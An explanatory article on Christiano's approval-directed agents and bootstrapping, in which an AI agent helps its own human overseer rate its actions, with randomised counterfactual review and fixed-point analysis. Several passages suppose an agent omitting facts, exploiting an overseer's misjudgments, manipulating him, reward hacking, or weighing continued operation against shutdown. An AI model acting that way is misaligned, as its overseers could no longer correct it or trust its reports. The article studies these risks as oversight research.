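# Approval-directed bootstrapping: using an AI agent to strengthen its own overseer

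## Approval-directed agents and why they need a capable overseer

Approval-directed bootstrapping is a proposal for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems that may become more capable than their human supervisors. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published it in December 2014. A person rates the actions an AI agent could take, and the agent takes the action it expects the person to rate highest. The person can ask the same agent for help choosing a rating. If the agent improves, its help should improve too, and so should the ratings that guide it.

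The proposal adds one step to the approval-directed agent, a design that Christiano had published about three weeks earlier. Without this step, an agent that acts on a person's approval cannot use any ability whose results the person fails to recognise as good. Christiano conceded this limitation in the earlier post, and bootstrapping is his main way around it.

### The steering problem and the posts of 2014

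Christiano had earlier asked, in *The Steering Problem* (2014), whether engineers could use software with human-level abilities to predict, plan and reason to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. He illustrates the difficulty with an AI whose job is to run an academic conference. Its designers could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good, but the requirements are complex and varied. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than those organisers. Or they could have it maximise their satisfaction with the event, but then the result would depend on how they evaluate it. A superficial evaluation leads to a conference optimised for superficial metrics, and an extensive one makes the conference much more expensive.

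The essay on approval-directed agents followed on 1 December 2014, and the short post on bootstrapping on 21 December. Christiano's *Recent AI safety work* lists both, with a third post, *Optimization and goals*, as ideas for building useful agents without goals. He added that he had become much more optimistic about solving versions of the steering problem, and concluded from this that the problem as he had stated it probably missed the hardest parts of AI safety. About a year later he restated the design in more general terms in a piece now available as *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing. Many readers know the 2014 posts by their autumn 2018 dates, because Christiano (2018) reissued them in *Iterated Amplification* as background to a later scheme.

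### The rule

In the essay, Hugh is the human overseer and Arthur is the agent. Christiano describes how Arthur chooses every action in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This report writes Hugh's rating of action *a* as *R*(*a*), on a scale from 0 to 1, so Arthur takes the action with the highest expected *R*(*a*).

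Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur only has to predict how Hugh would rate an action after long consideration. In the easiest version Christiano imagined, Arthur can query a system that assigns a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur asks it how good Hugh would say the action is if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. In the hardest version, Arthur has no shared vocabulary and must learn what "Hugh's approval" means from examples of his ratings. Christiano felt less comfortable with this version. He later remarked that it most resembles systems trained almost end to end by gradient descent, the method behind modern neural networks, and that he now thought the approach could work for such systems.

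One reader of the round-up thought Arthur was a simulation of Hugh and asked how it would differ from an uploaded copy of him. Christiano replied that an approval-directed agent no more simulates a person than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Both make predictions, which may be good or bad, and would approach a simulation only as their skill grew without limit. Engineers can therefore build a crude approval-directed agent now and a better one later.

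Since Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say, Arthur's choices depend heavily on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives, accepting a 1% risk of disaster to save a little time. Hugh can prevent this by judging the decision on what Arthur knew at the time, and rating a crossing highly only if Arthur knew it was safe. He can also scale the ratings to the stakes, for example by giving 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for driving onto one that collapses, and 0.995 for stopping. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stops. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both.

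### Judging actions instead of outcomes

A goal-directed agent chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects. In chess, it would look for moves that win games, whether or not anyone watching could see why they work, whereas Arthur looks for moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano considers this a drawback of his design, because an optimal agent would sometimes act for consequences that Hugh would welcome but could not have anticipated, and Arthur will not.

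In return, whoever has to define "good" has a far easier job. Christiano relates the design to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's values by describing how to find out what is good instead of stating it directly. One example, given in the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, is to appeal to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012) had already written out a precise goal of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. It was the first such specification he knew of that would not obviously end terribly, though he did not think it an adequate solution. By 2014 he described the process of reflection it relied on as truly outlandish.

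That extremity comes from judging outcomes. To say how good a whole future is, an overseer has to evaluate billions of years and worlds as strange to people today as today's world would be to the first farmers. Nobody can do that without becoming a very different and much wiser person. Judging a single action takes less. *Abstract approval-direction* illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To steer an AI toward the right box, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, not find out where it is, though he must use at least the evidence the AI has and think at least as long. In general, Christiano says, the overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, and nothing more. That is less than goal-directed designs require, but it is still a lot to ask of a human whose AI is better informed than he is.

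Researchers still work with the idea of scoring single actions by human judgment. A later example is a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed with Filan (2025). MONA optimises each action according to a human's sense of whether it is generally good, without credit for what later steps earn. This is meant to stop an agent from learning multi-step tricks that raise its reward without doing the intended job.

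Two objections question whether approval-directed agents really differ from goal-directed ones. One is that people approve of actions as steps toward something, so the difficult problem of human values has only moved. Christiano agreed that Hugh must think about his goals when he rates actions, but said he intended to move the difficulty into Arthur's predictions about Hugh, as prediction is a task AI researchers already work on.

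The other objection concerns Arthur's internal decisions. Arthur might run a calculation because the result will help it predict Hugh, which is itself goal-directed behaviour on a small scale. Christiano's answer was to make these decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. This can't continue to the lowest level, where a program moves data between registers because the next instruction requires it. Goal-directed systems also rest on fixed code and simple heuristics at that level. He nevertheless thought that the most important open question about the design was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour internally. In 2014 he also doubted that a blind search over possible agents, keeping whichever scores well on tests, could produce an approval-directed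 agent, because an agent that earns approval in the tests need not seek it elsewhere. He later withdrew that conclusion and wrote that such a search, or gradient descent, could probably produce one.

### The ceiling

Christiano says a drawback of the design is that the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits the quality of the decisions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both.

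Suppose that in a chess position, a queen sacrifice wins by force nine moves later. Hugh can follow a line for only four moves, even with hours to think, so he would rate the sacrifice 0.1 because it appears to lose the queen. He would rate a quiet developing move 0.6 because it looks sound. Arthur can follow a line for twelve moves and has found the win, but it correctly predicts Hugh's ratings and plays the quiet move. An agent that sees thirty moves ahead would play the same move, because Hugh's ratings would be the same. But if Hugh could follow a line for nine moves, or if someone showed him the winning line, he would rate the sacrifice 1 and the original Arthur would play it.

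Once Arthur can predict Hugh perfectly, making Arthur more capable doesn't change what it does. Christiano says that at that point approval-direction amounts to Arthur doing exactly what Hugh instructs. Arthur will also choose poorly if it predicts Hugh poorly, however wise Hugh is. But as AI systems improve, Arthur's predictions get better while Hugh's own abilities stay the same. Christiano listed among his main concerns whether an approval-directed agent can be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer. He was "cautiously optimistic".

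Besides wasting an agent's ability, a weak overseer can lead it to take bad actions. Hugh may mistakenly rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find and take that action. Christiano hoped that an agent whose internal steps also follow Hugh's approval would not search for such errors. Whether this is true affects whether an agent can manipulate its own overseer.

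### Why accept the ceiling at all

Hugh has little reason to use Arthur unless Arthur can do better than Hugh would by acting for himself. Christiano argues that this is possible because Arthur relies on hypothetical ratings, which lets one person oversee many agents at once. The hypothetical Hugh can also think about each decision for longer than would ever be practical, and can use powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

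Hugh can also judge smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines to explore next and let the search determine the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, each reflecting careful thought by Hugh, the whole system can play far better than Hugh does, even though his judgment still limits each choice. It is uncertain how far this approach extends. It needs tasks that break into steps a person can judge one at a time. Christiano also wrote, in reply to a critic, that his largest worry was whether sound high-level behaviour would emerge from approved low-level behaviour. He thought the process might be more brittle than its goal-directed counterpart.

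Beyond these boosts, he argued that an approval-directed agent commits its designers to very little. An AI with the wrong goal may never correct the mistake on its own, and a goal is only one of the things designers can get wrong for good. Others are:

- the decision theory, that is, the formal account of how to choose under uncertainty;
- the prior, the probabilities a system starts from before it sees any evidence;
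- the representation of values, including how to handle infinities and tiny probabilities.

An approval-directed agent may use a provisional answer to each of these questions. If an answer leads to an action the overseer recognises as repugnant, the overseer will rate that action badly and the agent will not take it. The agent can even change its own reasoning, or its overseer, if the current overseer approves. This protection only covers problems the overseer can recognise, so it weakens at the same point where the overseer's ability begins to limit the agent's performance.

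Christiano also claimed that the design fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially, Arthur will be lackadaisical, and people will soon notice unless Hugh has approved of actions that conceal the fault. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, would vigorously pursue the wrong thing and have a reason to hide the problem. If Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence goes unused, which trial and error can correct. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano extended the point to an agent that has strong instructions to turn off but calculates that it would serve its users better by continuing to run. The agent shuts down if the user would rate that action higher. He argued that Arthur does not need a fine understanding of people to behave this way, since even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove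 of actions that take control away from him.

These arguments rely on imagined cases that favor the design. An apathetic Hugh gives uniformly vague ratings, which leave a strong agent little to exploit. A diligent overseer who is wrong in some consistent way is a harder problem to dismiss, because he may give his highest rating to a bad action every time.

The boosts to Hugh have their own weakness, which Christiano described in the later essay. If engineers train the agent on examples, the method he preferred, someone has to produce the ratings. Hugh's unlimited hypothetical reflection is then reduced to what a real person can do, perhaps a week of work with the AI systems that exist at the time. Christiano called it a big open question whether that person would be well enough informed to evaluate the agent's decisions.

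He therefore planned to start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both in parallel. He thought this required only that each overseer approve of handing over to a more powerful one and be able to recognise an appropriate improvement. Small changes are easier to predict than large ones, and at every stage the people making the change have better assistants than before. Arthur is the most readily available of these assistants and could advise Hugh while he rates.

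## How the overseer consults the agent, step by step

Christiano's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* starts from the premise that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time. That agent can then oversee one that is smarter still, and so on, until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how intelligent the agents are.

In the bootstrapping post, Arthur advises Hugh while Hugh gives ratings, so every rating still comes from Hugh, however capable Arthur becomes. On Arbital, Christiano mentioned a different arrangement, in which Arthur itself oversees a more powerful successor and the human soon drops out of the process. He also suggested that Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer.

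### The question Hugh answers

Christiano defines the rating of action *a* as what Hugh would say if, instead of Arthur taking action *a*, someone asked Hugh, "How do you rate action *a*?" Because the action has not happened when Hugh rates it, any confusion or change in values it would cause him doesn't enter into the rating.

People can also create this situation by holding Arthur back, asking Hugh the question and recording his answer, whereas they can't observe what Hugh would think after a thousand years of reflection. Because Hugh is an ordinary person answering a question, he can use whatever tools he has, including Arthur. Christiano says that at this point "we get bootstrapping almost for free".

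To write the scheme formally, let *H*(*a*; *X*) be the rating Hugh would give action *a* if he could consult *X* while deciding. If *X* is nobody, this is the unaided rating *R*(*a*). The bootstrapped agent follows this rule:

Arthur takes the action *a* that maximises E[*H*(*a*; Arthur)].

E is the expected value given what Arthur knows. Arthur may be unsure how Hugh will judge the action and what answers Hugh will get when he asks for help.

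When Hugh has a question, he asks a new instance of Arthur, which follows the same rule because giving an answer is also an action. The new instance gives the answer it expects Hugh to rate highest as an answer to that question. It isn't trying to get the original proposal approved. While rating the answer, Hugh could consult another instance, which would also follow the rule.

Arthur therefore appears on both sides of the rule, just as "ancestors" appears on both sides of the definition "A person's ancestors are their parents and their parents' ancestors." That definition covers every generation in one sentence. Christiano's rule likewise covers every level of consultation, so he can say that it defines the entire infinite regress before Arthur takes its first action. The rule may still allow more than one way for Arthur to behave, since several sets of answers may be fixed points, meaning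 that they stay the same when Hugh reconsiders each answer with access to all the others.

A more cautious designer could avoid the self-reference by building a series of separate agents. The first would maximise E[*H*(*a*; nobody)], the second E[*H*(*a*; first agent)], and so on. Each agent's definition would depend only on the agent before it, and the first agent's would depend on Hugh alone. But the engineers would have to decide when each agent was good enough to freeze and use as an adviser. In Christiano's version, they train one agent throughout, and its advice improves as it trains.

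### How a few real ratings train the agent

The rule defines what Arthur should do, but Arthur still has to learn how Hugh would rate things. Christiano proposes to teach it by examples. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is some probability that the system asks Hugh to rate it. The engineers use these ratings, called reviews, to train a model of his judgment. When Hugh isn't asked, Arthur relies on the model.

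Christiano describes this kind of supervision more fully in *Human in counterfactual loop*. People who discuss machines that trade assets, operate heavy equipment or fight wars often distinguish three arrangements: the machine acts without supervision, it does what a human tells it, or it acts while a human watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the machine rarely consults a human but always does what it thinks the human would have told it to do.

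Whenever the machine needs feedback, it flips a biased coin, which in Christiano's example comes up heads about once in 100,000 flips. If the coin comes up heads, the machine gives a human the relevant context and asks for a judgment. Whichever way it lands, the machine predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. The human's real answer can arrive long after the decision, so a person can spend hours on something the machine decided in seconds. A group could also fill the human's role, and Christiano even imagines a democracy doing so.

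The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks from AI, recommended a $50,000 grant for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a project on this form of supervision led by Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. He presented the approach as a middle way between letting systems pursue goals that may be wrong and involving humans in every decision, which becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves.

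Because reviews are chosen at random, Arthur also can't tell in advance which actions Hugh will review and behave well only on those. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares his method with the usual one, in which engineers collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The usual method can fail because the world changes, or because the system has learned a coincidence that held only in the examples. Under Christiano's method, any decision may become a training example, and the system finds out only after it has decided. If the system can't predict the coin flip, it can't distinguish the cases it will be trained on from the rest, so good behavior on the training cases must carry over to the others.

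Christiano thought this precaution would be overkill in most cases, and would have been surprised if researchers ever really needed cryptographic random numbers to choose their training examples. He wanted to know whether extreme cases had a solution that was almost perfectly robust and required fairly little overhead. Finding one changed his view of human feedback. He had expected that it could only give a sophisticated AI extra information about goals its designers defined in some other way. He now thought training with humans could be part of the definition of correct behaviour, though he said many closely related issues remained open.

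Christiano's guarantee covers the system's behavior across many cases, so it offers little protection against rare disasters. Suppose Arthur makes a certain mistake once in a million actions, and Hugh reviews one action in 100,000. Hugh will then see the mistake about once in 100 billion actions. To help with this, Christiano also suggests on Arbital that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even if Arthur already knows what he wants. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

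If Hugh reviews only the actions Arthur proposes, he also can't correct Arthur's model when it wrongly gives a good action a low rating, because Arthur won't propose that action. The essay on approval-directed agents describes a version that avoids this problem, in which Arthur learns from examples and Hugh can rate any action at any time, including those Arthur did not choose.

Christiano gives two reasons why the probability of a review can't fall to zero. First, a human who steps in once a century may forget what the job is, although one person could stay in practice by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the machines need data, and how much they need depends on how well they understand people. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to any plan that involves dropping them, without having seen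 an example of a dropped box. A weaker system may have to consult its overseer regularly, but many similar systems can share the ratings.

Christiano was confident that good enough predictors would exist by the time AI reached broadly human level, because predicting a human's judgment never requires superhuman ability. This argument is convincing for an unaided human, but in bootstrapping Arthur has to predict an overseer who has Arthur's help, and together they may judge better than any person could alone. The scheme therefore needs predictors that keep improving beyond the level Christiano's argument covers.

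### One action through the loop

In the bridge example, Christiano noted that Hugh can more easily judge the crossing by what Arthur knew if he understands what Arthur is thinking, why, and which possibilities it is considering. Hugh can ask Arthur about these things if he can consult it.

Suppose Arthur is driving a loaded truck and can either cross an old bridge or take a detour that adds 40 minutes. It has recorded a sign with the bridge's weight limit. But Hugh gave most of the ratings it was trained on without asking about weight limits, so Arthur expects him to rate crossing higher than the detour and proposes to cross. The coin comes up heads, so the truck waits while Hugh reviews the proposal. The bridge looks sound to him, and on his own he would rate crossing 0.8 and the detour 0.5. He then consults a new instance of Arthur. The table tracks his ratings through the consultation,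 using invented figures.

| Hugh's question | Arthur's answer | Crossing | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Do you know of anything that could make the bridge unsafe? | A sign at the last junction gives a limit of 10 tonnes. | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| How much does the truck weigh? | About 12 tonnes, according to the loading record. | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Could the record be wrong? | The depot weighed the truck this morning, and nobody has unloaded it since. | 0.05 | 0.85 |
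| Would the delay harm the delivery? | No, the customer accepts deliveries until evening. | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Hugh records 0.05 for crossing and 0.95 for the detour, and both ratings become training data. After enough reviews like this one, Arthur will expect Hugh to ask about weight limits and take the detour without waiting for a review. If Hugh had rated the proposal on his own, he would have recorded 0.8 for crossing and taught Arthur to cross.

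An instance chooses each answer in the table by predicting how Hugh would rate the possible replies if he reviewed them. When Hugh asks his first question, the new instance might consider replying "No, nothing" or mentioning the sign. If Hugh reviewed "No, nothing", he could ask a further instance whether the truck's cameras had recorded any signs, and would then give the reply a low rating. The new instance therefore mentions the sign.

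Usually nobody carries out this second review. The new instance predicts the result and answers at once, so an endless chain of possible consultations doesn't take forever. The coin applies to answers as well as driving decisions. If it comes up heads for the reply about the sign, Hugh or a colleague rates that reply, perhaps the next day, and Arthur learns from the rating. Hugh's review of the bridge proposal doesn't have to wait for that rating.

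The example works only if at least one instance of Arthur tells Hugh about the sign. If every instance left it out, Hugh would find nothing wrong with "No, nothing" and would reward the omission in his reviews.

Consulting Arthur can also help Hugh evaluate moves he couldn't judge alone. In the earlier chess example, a queen sacrifice wins in nine moves, but Hugh can see only four moves ahead. Arthur can show him the position five moves into the winning line, and Hugh can work out the last four moves himself. Hugh then has to ask how the opponent might defend differently along the way, and he will need to ask further questions about some of those defences. Carefully reviewing a single move could easily take dozens of calls to Arthur.

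### The weak start

The definition assumes that Hugh consults an Arthur that already predicts his assisted judgment as well as it can. At the start of training, Arthur can't do this because it has no ratings to learn from. Its answers are of little use, so a sensible Hugh gives roughly the rating he would have given alone, and *H*(*a*; Arthur) begins close to *R*(*a*).

These first ratings teach Arthur to give answers that an unaided person can recognise as good, such as a weight copied correctly from a loading record. These answers help Hugh judge somewhat better, and his judgments then teach Arthur to give better answers. In Christiano's description, Hugh and Arthur together become more intelligent as Arthur acquires data, so Arthur's later data come from a more intelligent overseer. The regress, which the rule defined all at once, therefore unfolds gradually as reviews arrive.

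Arthur therefore has to predict an overseer who keeps changing. Hugh may have given several overloaded trucks a rating of 0.8 before he had help, and he now gives 0.05 in the same situation. A model that treats all these ratings alike will predict something in between, which is higher than Hugh would now give. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano usually imagines learners that track when each example arrived, so they can follow trends or anticipate changes. He thought people could mostly ignore this issue for now. It is harder to ignore in bootstrapping, because the purpose is to change the overseer's judgment.

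Christiano says only that Arthur "might not be such a useful assistant" before it has data. An inexperienced adviser can also do harm. If Arthur wrongly tells Hugh that the truck weighs 8 tonnes and Hugh believes it, he may rate crossing 0.9, which is worse than the 0.8 he would have given alone. That rating then enters the training data. For the process to start well, Hugh has to know which answers to ignore even while Arthur is least able to help him.

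### The cost in human time

Random reviews keep Hugh's workload small, but consultation adds to it, because each answer Arthur gives him may itself need a review. Christiano gives no figures for this, and the arithmetic here is this reference's own. Suppose Hugh makes *k* calls to Arthur during each review, and the system selects each call for review with probability *p*. On average, one review leads to *kp* further reviews, each of which leads to *kp* more. The expected total, including the first review, is

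1 + *kp* + (*kp*)² + … = 1/(1 − *kp*), as long as *kp* is below 1.

If *p* = 1% and Hugh makes 20 calls per review, each initial review results in 1.25 reviews on average, counting itself. At 80 calls, the average is 5. At 100 calls, each review leads directly to one more on average, so the expected total is infinite.

Suppose that Arthur takes 10,000 actions and that each review takes Hugh three hours. Without consulting Arthur, Hugh would need 30,000 hours to review every action, or 300 hours to review 1% of them. If he reviews 1% and calls Arthur 20 times per review, the expected time rises to 375 hours. With 80 calls per review, it rises to 1,500 hours. The time increases so steeply near the limit that going from 80 calls to 90 doubles it to 3,000 hours.

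Christiano's example of one review in 100,000 decisions almost removes this problem. Even 80 calls per review would add less than 0.1% to the work. But 10,000 actions would then produce only 0.1 reviews on average, so Arthur would need either a very large number of actions or extensive prior knowledge about people.

A sensible schedule would change both the fraction of calls reviewed and the number of calls Hugh makes per review as training proceeds. A new Arthur needs many reviews, perhaps one for every ten calls, so Hugh has to make fewer than ten calls per review. He loses little from this limit, because a new Arthur has few useful answers to give. Later, when Arthur predicts Hugh well, the system can review a smaller fraction of calls and Hugh can ask many more questions. The system could also review Arthur's answers less often than its actions in the world. That would save time, but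 it would produce fewer real ratings of the advice on which Hugh bases his judgments.

### The approval of the overseer and agent together

Christiano posted *Recent AI safety work* on 30 December 2014. In his reply to the reader who asked there about uploaded copies of Hugh, he also said that when the overseer uses the agent's help, the result is "a form of implicit bootstrapping", because the agent is then maximising the approval of the overseer and agent together.

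The bootstrapping is implicit because nobody has to design a series of stronger overseers. The engineers specify one overseer, Hugh with access to Arthur, and any improvement in Arthur also improves that overseer. Hugh still decides the rating. Arthur influences the rating through its answers, which Hugh can also judge.

Christiano also wrote that unlimited computing power would produce an emulation of the overseer with infinite time to think. More precisely, the emulated overseer could create copies of itself and see their outputs immediately, and those copies could delegate to further copies. An emulated Hugh judging the bridge proposal could ask one copy about the truck's weight and another about the delay, and each copy could divide its question further before answering.

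He hoped that a real system would get as close to this ideal as its limited abilities allowed, just as a goal-directed system would move toward perfectly rational behaviour. The comparison works only if the endless chain of copies has a definite answer for the real system to approach.

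## What the endless consultation defines, and when it has one answer

Hugh's rating depends on what Arthur tells him, which in turn depends on how Hugh would rate it. A self-referential rule like this can have no solution, as with "This sentence is false," or more than one, in which case it doesn't settle what Arthur should do. The endless consultation always has at least one solution if answers can be random. Whether it has exactly one depends on what Hugh asks and how he uses the answers.

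### Considered judgment

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, on Arbital, Christiano works through the self-reference using answers to questions instead of ratings of actions. The answers to most complicated questions depend on the answers to other questions. How long a flight takes, for example, depends on the weather, the crew and congestion at the destination, and the crew's competence depends on that of each member. Ideally, a person would learn the right answers to all these questions before answering the original one. Christiano therefore imagines giving the person a few days, their usual tools and an oracle that immediately returns their considered judgment on any other question. That judgment is the answer they would have given if they had started with that question, with the same few days and the same oracle.

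To make this precise, he represents questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte. *J* is a function that takes a question and returns an answer, which may be random. *R*[*Q* | *J*] is the answer the person gives to question *Q* when they can call *J* as often as they like, and *R*[*J*] is the function that returns this answer for every *Q*. (The square brackets distinguish it from *R*(*a*), Hugh's unaided rating of an action.) Only *Q* and *J* vary, while the person and their surroundings stay the same, as if the same few days began again each time.

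*J* is the person's considered judgment if

*J* = *R*[*J*].

Such a *J* is a fixed point, since reconsidering with its help changes none of the answers. Anyone who can compute *J* can check this without building an infinite tower of advisers, because they can find *R*[*Q* | *J*] by giving the person *J* and a few days.

Christiano suggests viewing *R*[*J*] as an improved version of *J*, since the person can call *J* any number of times and should in some sense do at least as well. That is plausible if the person checks what *J* returns, but the definition doesn't guarantee that *R*[*J*] is at least as good as *J*. A person who trusts a bad *J* too readily can do worse than they would alone.

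### Why a solution always exists

Suppose a person trying to answer a yes-or-no question asks *J* that same question and then gives the opposite answer. If *J* always returns the same answer, it can't equal *R*[*J*]. But if *J* returns yes half the time, the person also says yes half the time, so there is no contradiction.

Christiano uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that some randomised *J* always works. For a single yes-or-no question, let *q* be the probability that *J* says yes, and *g*(*q*) the probability that the person then says yes. The graph of *g* is a curve in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. It starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because a probability can't be below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because a probability can't be above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point *g*(*q*) = *q*.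 Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of probabilities at once. The one-gigabyte limit keeps the number of possible questions and answers finite, though very large.

The curve has no jumps because the person has time for only a limited number of calls. If someone calls *J* twice and says yes only if both answers are yes, they say yes with probability *q*². Any other procedure with a limited number of calls also gives a polynomial in *J*'s probabilities, and polynomials are continuous. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use the same kind of polynomial in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) for computer programs that consult an oracle about one another.

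Their reflective oracle takes a program and a threshold *p*, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below *p*, and may answer at random if the two are equal. The program can also call the oracle. In one of their examples, a program calls the oracle to check whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 1 if the oracle returns no and 0 if it returns yes. If the program output 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always return yes and the program would always output 0. If it output 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always return no and the program would always output 1. The program must therefore output 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

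Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle of this kind exists for all such programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) presents a simpler version of the proof. It uses an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that sometimes allow a range of answers, as the oracle's rule does when the probability equals *p*.

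### One solution, several or infinitely many

These theorems show that a solution exists, but there may be others. The table gives four ways a person might answer one yes-or-no question by putting the same question to *J*. The last column shows the result of starting with a *J* that never says yes and repeatedly replacing *J* with *R*[*J*], which is roughly how a learner would approach a fixed point.

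| What the person does | Condition on *q* | Solutions | Repeated rounds from *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies *J* | *q* = *q* | Every value from 0 to 1 | Stays at 0 |
| Contradicts *J* | *q* = 1 − *q* | 1/2 | Alternates between 1 and 0 |
| Says yes independently 10% of the time, otherwise copies *J* | *q* = 0.1 + 0.9*q* | 1 | Rises toward 1, passing 90% after 22 rounds |
| Says yes independently 10% of the time, otherwise asks *J* three times and follows the majority | *q* = 0.1 + 0.9(3*q*² − 2*q*³) | 1/6, 1/3 and 1 | Rises toward 1/6 |

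If a person simply copies *J*, every answer is self-consistent. There is only one self-consistent answer for a person who contradicts *J*, but repeated rounds of consultation never reach it unless the learner averages over them.

In the third case, a little independent judgment leaves only one solution, but that solution may be wrong. The answer is certain to be yes because the person never says no independently. If they also said no independently 5% of the time, the condition would be *q* = 0.10 + 0.85*q*, and *q* would be 2/3. This is the share of yes answers among the person's independent answers, so copying *J* the rest of the time adds no information.

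The fourth person seems more careful than the third, but has three solutions instead of one. A majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency *J* has. If *J* answers yes 10% of the time, the majority of three calls is yes only 2.8% of the time. A *J* that starts with a near-zero chance of answering yes therefore stays there, while one that starts above 1/3 moves toward always answering yes.

In the truck example, Arthur's reply about the road sign can also have two solutions, one where every instance mentions the sign and one where every instance leaves it out.

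Fallenstein and colleagues give a general reason to expect such cases. They show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If two players each win a dollar for choosing the same side of a coin, it is an equilibrium for both to choose heads, both to choose tails or both to choose at random. So at least three oracles satisfy the definition and give different answers about what the players will do.

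### Consultations that come to an end

Hugh can remove the ambiguity by asking only questions that eventually lead to ones he can answer without help. Such consultations are well-founded. Arbital illustrates them with the question "Does White win this game of chess?" The person considers each of White's moves and asks *J* whether White wins from the resulting position. When they reach checkmate, they can report the result.

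This leaves only one solution because the questions can be sorted into levels. Level 0 contains the questions a person answers without consulting *J*, level 1 contains those that depend only on level 0, and so on. All fixed points must agree at level 0, because *J* has no influence there, so they must also agree at level 1 and at each level above. Repeated rounds also find these answers from any starting *J*. The first round settles level 0, the second settles level 1, and the 31st settles level 30.

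Chess positions can repeat, however. If both players only shuffle a rook back and forth, whether White wins from the first position depends on whether White wins from the second, and vice versa. The game is a draw, but answering "White wins" for both positions would be equally consistent. The person can fix this by including a move counter in the question and calling the game a draw when the counter runs out. Christiano considered this easy in chess, but it is harder when nobody can tell in advance which questions will lead back to one another, as with questions about the best way to reach the moon.

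Some of the most powerful ways to use *J* are also deliberately circular. Suppose a person asked "What is the best plan?" searches for one, then asks *J* the same question and adopts *J*'s plan if it is better than their own. If the search finds the best plan just 1% of the time, the probability *q* that the person ends up with the best plan satisfies *q* = 0.01 + 0.99*q*. The only solution is *q* = 1, which means they end up with the best plan every time.

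Christiano called this approach dangerous. It selects whichever plan wins the person's comparisons, which may be the most persuasive one. If a harmful plan looks better to the person than every honest plan, and their search produces it one time in a million, the same equation makes that plan the only solution, so a fixed point can act as an extremely thorough search that nobody intended to run.

### Answers that reproduce themselves

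Christiano's most extreme case is an answer he calls a virus, *V*. Anyone who reads *V* while working on a question gives *V* as their own answer. If *J* returns *V* to every question, the person reads *V* and returns it too, so *J* = *R*[*J*] and *V* counts as the person's considered judgment.

On Arbital, he thought this outcome unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and would have no reason to reply to them with a complicated virus. He was also unsure whether any text could have this effect. He took more seriously a milder version in which a misleading answer spreads through related questions without copying itself perfectly or succeeding every time. Circular questions and exhaustive searches make this version more plausible.

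Christiano hoped that people could prevent this by examining their own reasoning in great detail. Before each step, they could ask *J* whether that step might introduce an error. They could repeat a check in several ways and compare the results, or ask whether looking at an answer might lead them to make a mistake. They could also divide the work into much smaller questions. If no amount of scrutiny were enough, he would limit the person to well-founded questions.

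These precautions can fail because *J* also answers the questions about safety. If *J* returns *V* for every question, it returns *V* when the person asks whether *V* is safe to read. Consulting more copies of the person doesn't necessarily help. As *universality and security amplification* points out, an argument clever enough to turn one copy of a person against the group's work will turn ten copies. A check protects against such an answer only if it can succeed where the original reasoning failed, for example because the checker sees only a small part of the argument.

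Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where the critical question is whether an error-correcting step introduces more errors than it removes. Suppose that in each round of reconsideration, the person spoils 2% of the right answers and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, the next round's share is

0.02(1 − *w*) + 0.80*w* = 0.02 + 0.78*w*.

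The share of wrong answers settles at *w* = 0.02/0.22, or about 9%. To get it down to 1% with the same rate of repair, the person could spoil no more than about 0.2% of right answers per round.

These figures assume that one wrong answer doesn't make others more likely to be wrong. In a network of consultations it may, because the person uses other answers to work out each new one. Suppose each round spoils a share of the right answers equal to 2% plus half the current share of wrong answers. If the repair rate is still 20%, about 62% of answers end up wrong.

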